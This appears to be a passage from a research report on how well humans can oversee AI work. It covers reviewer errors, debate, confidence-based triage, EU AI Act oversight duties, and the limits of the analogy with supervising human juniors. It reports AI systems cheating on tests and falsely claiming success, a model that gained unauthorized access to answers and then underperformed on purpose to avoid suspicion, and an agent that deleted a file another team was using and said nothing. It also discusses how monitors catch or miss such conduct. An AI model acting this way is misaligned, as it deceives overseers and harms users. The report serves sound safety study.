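Litvak stresses how much the systems differed in the errors they caught, but they also missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. Each of the eleven configurations he tested missed between 29 and 70 errors, and all eleven missed the same seven. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of errors missed by all eleven would have been about 0.02. Some configurations were the same model with different settings, and some errors were probably hard for any reader.

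Goel and colleagues found a similar overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how often language models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for each model's accuracy. More capable models tended to make more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Adding a different AI reviewer can still help a lot, as it did in Litvak's test, but the benefit may shrink as models improve. Litvak's test may also understate the problem because he planted the errors. An AI reviewer might be even less likely to notice errors that a similar system had made itself.

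### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

An AI assistant can also gather evidence for a human reviewer without giving its own opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at Google DeepMind. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with several kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences for which the fact-checker's confidence was low.

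The workers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had selected. No other kind of help produced a significant gain.

| Workers' accuracy | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Workers who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence reached 86% accuracy when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Workers who saw only the evidence had less of a conclusion to defer to.

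The gain of four percentage points may have been luck, because Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help and there was a fair chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance by chance. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score now made them significantly worse than having no help. An organization that chose a form of help by testing it on new reviewers might therefore hinder them a few months later.

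### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

Jain and colleagues also used the AI fact-checker's confidence to decide which sentences people needed to check. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured how often it gave the same answer. If no more than 62% of the usable runs agreed, people decided by majority vote. Otherwise, the AI's answer stood.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
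|---|---|
| People alone, one at a time | 75.1% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Divided by the AI's confidence | 89.3% |
| Divided, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Dividing the work helped because people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was uncertain, scoring 71.3% to its 60.5%, although they did worse overall. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff after seeing the results, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works. The last gain, from 89.3% to 91.3%, may also be partly due to practice, since the people who saw the evidence took part later. In the final round, dividing the work reached 90.3% without evidence from the AI.

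With this method, nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes. The published figures imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong and was confident about roughly 125 of them. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%.

A Swedish trial avoided this problem by having a radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI helped decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. The AI also helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

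Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, with equally few false alarms. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. These rates of detection are unusually informative because they take account of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include many that readers missed. There were 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, the figure in AusDoc's headline, but that difference could easily be chance. The trial also can't separate the effect of dividing the work from that of helping readers look.

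### Debates between models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone could recognize it when the opposing system pointed it out.

Experiments that give human judges arguments for competing answers have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that such arguments didn't help people answer questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate in front of judges who hadn't read the text. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. The 60% is a weak baseline, because those judges were answering two-choice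 questions about a text they couldn't see.

In Jain's test of debate, workers read one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. They were no more accurate than workers without help, whether the fact-checker was right or wrong. Recchia's participants (section 6) also gained little overall from reading arguments for both answers. A likely explanation is that debate helps most when the debaters can quote evidence that the judge can't get otherwise, and Jain's workers could search the web themselves.

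### Human checkpoints in AI-run research

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human checkpoints on a team of AI agents doing social science research. In the supervised version, a person approved the research question, the study design and the decision to publish, and fixed programs handled the data and statistics. In the other version, the agents wrote their own code and worked from start to finish without approval. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

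In the main experiment, 16 of the 100 supervised runs failed, compared with 72 of the 100 unsupervised ones. But the scoring favored human review. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the person refused to publish a flawed study, while the unsupervised agents could not refuse. Under this rule, a person who rejected every study would have had no failures.

Three experts also graded the runs and judged the study design credible in 65% of the supervised runs and 31% of the unsupervised ones. So 35 supervised runs lacked a credible design, but only 16 counted as failures. If all 35 had counted, supervision would have cut failures by about half at most, instead of by more than three-quarters. That would still be a large improvement, and stopping a bad study is useful even though it doesn't produce a good one.

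The checkpoints also don't account for all of the improvement. In 80 more runs, the researchers switched the checkpoints and the fixed programs on and off separately.

| Failure rate (20 runs each) | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Across all rows, 13 of 40 runs with checkpoints failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The fixed programs made a somewhat larger difference. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long people spent at each checkpoint, so we don't know how much of their time the improvement took.

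### Work better than the reviewer's own

Few of these remedies have been tested in the hardest case, in which the work is better than the reviewer could produce. The second readers, nurses and audit managers mostly checked people with similar or less skill. In Zhu's experiment, most of the unsupervised AI research was bad enough for experts to reject.

Jain's fact-checker was more accurate than the workers overall, but the researchers compared the kinds of help on sentences where the workers did better than the AI. CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding bugs, but nobody measured whether the contractors could have written better code than ChatGPT. The contractors also seldom had to find an error that CriticGPT had missed.

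The debate experiments come closer, because the debaters knew things that the judges didn't. But the judges knew less mainly because the researchers had withheld the text, and a judge who can't follow an advanced proof may not benefit from seeing more of it. Neither of the remedies that Recchia tested (section 6) clearly helped non-experts review a model that was at least as accurate as they were. Independent second reviews, planted errors and face-to-face questioning have not been tested in a comparable way on AI work that is better than the reviewer's own.

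## Whether findings about human juniors carry over to capable AI

Without direct tests, the case for human review of capable AI rests partly on an analogy with human juniors. The analogy depends on seven assumptions:

- Checking work is easier than doing it.
- The reviewer knows at least as much as the subordinate.
- The subordinate's errors look like errors people already know.
- Nothing has selected the errors for being hard to see.
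- Errors in different pieces of work are independent.
- The subordinate reports its doubts and failures honestly.
- Someone later finds and corrects the mistakes that escape.

None of these is entirely true of residents or junior auditors, so what matters is how much less true they are of AI.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument that most of them will fail. The paper comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It concerns a plan to have AI agents take over more and more of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. At each stage, agents and human researchers would together assess whether the next, more capable agent was safe to use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage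 it, because the research would contain the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They support this with reasoning and a few examples, but ran no experiment of their own.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Jan Leike, who used to co-lead alignment research at OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, is the best-known defender of the idea that evaluating work is easier than generating it. He calls this "a very general principle" in the opening of his 2022 essay, which is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan (2023), he said it is much easier to read a research paper and see that the idea and the results are good than to produce the paper, though he didn't claim that this made evaluation easy.

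Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives clearer cases. A Sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any user can quickly tell whether the site works. However, a user can't tell whether it is secure.

Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. This doesn't necessarily support Leike, because it only concerns problems whose solutions are quick to check. Other answers are easy to produce but hard to check. For example, a computer can instantly produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to confirm that property from the product alone. Checking becomes easy if whoever made the number also supplies the two primes,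 so the difficulty of checking depends partly on what the worker has to supply along with the answer.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, thinks that checking is usually hard. If he researched a random object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would expect to find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem with AI systems that do alignment research, since the people delegating it don't know what to look for. The discussion below his essay includes the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. To prove that the code does what the client wants, someone would first have to write down exactly what the client wants, which could take as much work as writing the code.

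Other commenters reply that a mediocre refrigerator is still far better than one the buyer could build, and that people gain enormously from relying on each other's work. A reviewer can also refuse anything he can't follow and ask for a simpler version. That doesn't help when he is confident and wrong. An AI critic can help in some of those cases, because a specific flaw is usually quick to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But a long list of confirmed flaws doesn't show that no others remain.

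Checking may be quick partly because reviewers leave much of the work unchecked, as the experiments in section 5 suggest. Auditors and journal reviewers in those experiments usually missed at least half of the planted errors. Someone who has to certify that a paper has no serious errors needs to check more thoroughly than that.

Tasks without a clear test, or "fuzzy" tasks, are the hardest to check, though some are easy to judge. Nearly everyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, for example, without being able to define one. Bowkis and colleagues, who use the term "fuzzy", worry about the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, and think alignment research has many. One example is deciding how much an honesty test on today's AI systems reveals about future ones.

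Leike acknowledges in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and didn't make much progress. He doesn't consider this fatal, because other parts of alignment research have measurable goals and judgements of taste take up little of his colleagues' time. A commenter on the essay objects that such judgements are part of all the work. Even an agent that writes routine research code decides what to plot and which odd results to mention, and it isn't practical to double-check every choice.

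### Reviewers who know less

An attending usually knows more medicine than a resident. Leike argues that human researchers can stay in a similar position long enough to make one AI researcher of roughly human ability trustworthy. They can still read and understand what AI systems produce, and this system would be working in their own field. It could then work out how to align more capable systems, so the human researchers would only have to align this one themselves.

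But AI systems don't reach human level at everything at once, as Leike himself told Filan. By the time a system's weakest research skill matches a person's, its strongest may be far beyond human level. So parts of its work could become impossible for people to follow before the whole system matched a human researcher. Leike also described a small OpenAI experiment in which people who couldn't program used AI assistance to look for problems in code, but didn't know the right questions to ask.

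Leike's main answer is to give the reviewer an AI assistant trained only to help with evaluation, which should be easier to supervise. The person and the assistant then supervise a more capable system together, and so on. Filan worried that the assistant might learn to write criticisms that merely sound right. Leike agreed the concern was serious and suggested measuring it, for example by training a model to deceive and seeing whether reviewers with assistants caught it. Bowkis and colleagues add that splitting a hard judgement into parts helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, which nobody has shown for this kind of research.

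But a reviewer who knows less overall can still improve the work by correcting what he knows better and leaving the rest alone. Staff auditors found more mechanical errors than their seniors did, and the eye doctors in section 7 adapted generic AI answers to local practice. Leaving the rest alone may be harder, since the supervisors in Vedadi's study made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than they improved them.

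### Unfamiliar mistakes

AI systems learn largely from human writing, so many of their mistakes are ones people make too. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but they predict that AI agents will also make "alien" mistakes. For example, an agent might design a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and save it as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to a model that saw the filename. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Models can also identify who wrote a text from subtle clues, so details that no reviewer would consider could reveal that a model is being tested.

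The filename is a hypothetical example, and it would be obvious to anyone who looked. Strange errors may even stand out more than familiar ones. Reviewers can also learn to look for new kinds of error. Few lawyers in 2022 would have suspected that a colleague's brief cited nonexistent cases, and now the risk is well known. But someone had to find the first invented citations, and a court or an opponent could do that by looking them up. A reviewer would notice the filename only by reading the test's files with the model's point of view in mind.

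No experiment has compared how well reviewers catch familiar and unfamiliar errors in the same AI-written work. The baggage-screening results in section 2 give some reason for concern, because players missed most of the items that appeared very rarely, even though they had seen pictures of what to look for.

### Errors that survive training

Bowkis and colleagues expect training on people's ratings (section 6) to remove the errors reviewers notice and leave those they are least likely to catch.

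In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 40 |
| Errors reviewers catch | 55 | 12.5 |
| Escaped errors | 45 | 32.5 |
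| Detection rate | 55% | 28% |

The detection rate falls by half even though the reviewers are as good as before, but fewer errors escape because the model makes fewer. Selection alone therefore doesn't make reviewed work worse, but the work does get worse if training also teaches the model new errors that look right to reviewers, as Wen's disputed experiment in section 6 suggested. The total number of escaped errors can also rise if the better model does much more work.

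Human trainees are under similar pressure, because a resident learns from the corrections of attendings who have blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues think the pressure is greater for AI, but they don't measure it. Their view is plausible, because a model can learn from many more judgements than a trainee can.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a related premise, that training can teach a model to aim at whatever it thinks will score well. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In this kind of training, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs.

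The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. Both copies then did coding tasks in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish the task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

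| What the documents claimed | Earlier version of o3 | Later version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. The same tendency grew during training on average across 14 coding tests of harmless choices, such as the style of quotation marks, though results varied by test. In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the model decided to ignore the user's request for an odd number when accompanying data suggested that the grader rewarded even ones.

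These were unfinished versions of one model, and further training may change the tendency. The grader in the documents was also automated, so the experiment doesn't show that models exploit what human reviewers overlook. But it does support the premise that training can make a model put its grader's verdict ahead of what its developers want. If the grader is a person who overlooks certain errors, such a model would have little reason to avoid them.

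Developers can reduce the pressure by keeping some checks out of training. Leike calls these validation methods. For instance, a company could have a separate group of experts review a sample of the work and never train on their verdicts. If the experts found many errors that the usual reviewers had passed, the company would know that errors were building up where those reviewers didn't look. This check wouldn't reveal errors that the experts also missed.

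### The same mistake in every copy

A company that runs 20,000 copies of one AI model may get the same mistake from all of them, whereas 20 residents in a hospital department make partly different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues consider shared mistakes especially dangerous when people combine many results into one conclusion. In their example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

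Suppose each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten share a theory that has a 10% chance of being false, and all of them are wrong if it is, the chance is at least 10%. A reviewer who checked each paper separately and found nothing wrong could still be badly overconfident about the ten together.

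People share assumptions too. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, which Bowkis and colleagues use as an example of a whole field going wrong. The comment on Leike's essay argues that human science usually recovers because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. Leike suggests having AI models replicate the most interesting results many times, but models that share the original model's mistake will repeat it. Using models from different developers would help more, though section 9 described evidence that they also share blind spots.

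Shared errors can be easier for a supervisor to find and correct, an advantage Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss. If an error appears in 5% of a model's work, a random sample of 59 pieces has a 95% chance of containing it. Once someone recognizes the error, the developer can search for it in the rest of the work and try to correct it in every copy of the model. A supervisor of 50 juniors with different weaknesses would have to sample and correct each one separately. This advantage applies only to errors that a reviewer can recognize, so sampling wouldn't expose a false theory that everyone believes.

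### Subordinates that don't own up

Supervisors rely on subordinates to say when they are unsure or have failed. Residents sometimes hide mistakes, as section 3 described, and AI systems can be just as unreliable. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on larger and more difficult tasks, which are also the hardest to check.

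The most revealing tests use tasks no one could complete, since the only honest response is to admit failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' results for impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

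Later figures show that models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

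In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A supervisor who saw only that there was now enough space would have no reason to look further.

The low rates are good evidence that developers can make cheating much rarer. Leike also reports that Anthropic's automated audits, which he calls very imperfect, found a large drop in misbehavior during 2025. But a 0.8% rate would still mean cheating in eight of every 1,000 tasks, if real tasks were as tempting as the test's. An agent that rarely cheats may also fail to mention its doubts, since disclosing them is a different kind of honesty from not cheating.

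Models may behave better when they recognize a test, too. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user's and a grader's preferences as a test and sided with the user. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 real cases in which agents acted clearly against users' intentions, 25 of which had elements of both overreach and concealment. Like the malpractice files in section 3, the list can't show how often such incidents happen.

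Leike has proposed a way to measure how often a model fails to report flaws it can detect. The test uses two copies of the model, so a hospital can't run it on a resident. Researchers plant flaws in some answers, train one copy to tell the flawed answers from the good ones, and ask the other to criticize the answers. They then compare how often each copy detects the flaws. If the first copy recognized 90% of the flawed answers and the second mentioned the flaw in only 60%, the model could apparently detect many flaws that it didn't report.

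### Finding mistakes later

Errors that reviewers miss can still be caught later. A patient with a missed fracture comes back because it still hurts, and another doctor finds it. Users report bugs, and scientists fail to replicate each other's results. Review can miss many errors and still be adequate if they are corrected quickly and do little harm. Belief in the ether did little harm before physicists gave it up, after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 counted against it.

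Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this. A mistaken conclusion that an AI system is safe could lead a company to deploy it, and the system might do catastrophic harm before anyone found the mistake. They acknowledge that people can often catch misbehavior in current models, which gives researchers some practice. But methods that work on those models may fail on more capable ones.

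People also don't always learn what went wrong from later failures. In another example from the discussion of Wentworth's essay, 100 workers each make one part of a complicated product, and the product fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, a worker may be unable to tell whether his part caused the failure.

Organizations can also misread the errors they catch. Naito points out that an institution's feedback responds only to detected errors, while undetected errors grow with the volume of work. A drop in corrections may mean weaker checking rather than better work, as with the discrepancy rates in section 1.

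So the assumption is reasonable for a draft that someone will use and test, or a software change that a company can easily undo. It is much weaker for irreversible actions and for reports that lead to them. Leike hopes to limit the danger by making each AI system only a little more capable than the one before, so that people have a chance to adapt their safeguards.

Bowkis and colleagues say that AI-written alignment research could contain more errors after human review than comparable human research. They give good reasons to expect detection rates to fall, but the number of errors left after review also depends on how many the AI makes. In the table above, reviewed work improved even though the detection rate halved. Without an estimate of the AI's error rate, their argument can't show that the reviewed research would be worse than what people produce.

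### Ways in which AI is easier to supervise

An AI system is easier to test than a human subordinate in several respects. A supervisor can run it on the same case 50 times and see how often its answer changes, whereas a resident who saw the same patient 50 times would remember the earlier visits. She can also change one detail, such as whether the patient's ankles are swollen, and see whether the diagnosis changes. Højmark's experiment went further and gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs.

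Developers can also log everything an AI agent does and search the logs later if they begin to suspect a new kind of error. A hospital has no such record of a resident's nights on call. The AI Security Institute found cheating in its July tests by having another AI model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. It refined the monitor to reduce false positives and warned that it may still have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, searched old transcripts that researchers had collected for other purposes and found agents that had solved test problems by obtaining information they weren't supposed to have. People then confirmed each instance of successful cheating.

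Testing an AI system is also cheaper than testing a human junior. A company can give the system thousands of planted cases before using it on real patients, have several other models check its work, and repeat the tests after every update. The system also doesn't get tired overnight, though the person reviewing its work may.

These advantages help most against careless or inconsistent errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, rerunning it only makes the answer look more reliable. Planted cases are less useful if the model can recognize them as tests. Logs depend on what the system reveals, and the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that models are starting to show less of the reasoning that monitors rely on. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute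 also expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

These methods also help only if someone uses them. An attending who asks a resident a question gets an answer in seconds, but a clinic would need staff and software to rerun cases, search logs and maintain a set of planted errors. Reviewers who see only a finished draft get none of these advantages, and neither did most of the reviewers in section 6.

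### The legal duty to oversee AI

Some laws require human oversight of AI. The best known is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them.

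The Act originally required these rules to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A person can override a wrong output only after noticing that it is wrong, so the duty relies on several of the assumptions above. The overseer must know enough to recognize the error, and the system must reveal enough to make it visible. Naito argues that such rules also assume that reviewers will have enough time, however much output there is. He cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

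Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies may also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to justify using a faulty algorithm and to avoid responsibility for it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human overseer in such a case a "moral crumple zone", because he takes the blame for a system he couldn't really control. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

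The Act has other safeguards besides Article 14. Other articles require high-risk systems to keep logs and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which makes use of some of the ways AI is easier to supervise than a person. But Article 14 doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so a company could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and never find out what share of errors they catch.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Whether they actually check separately matters a great deal, because the nurses in section 9 were also supposed to check independently and rarely did.
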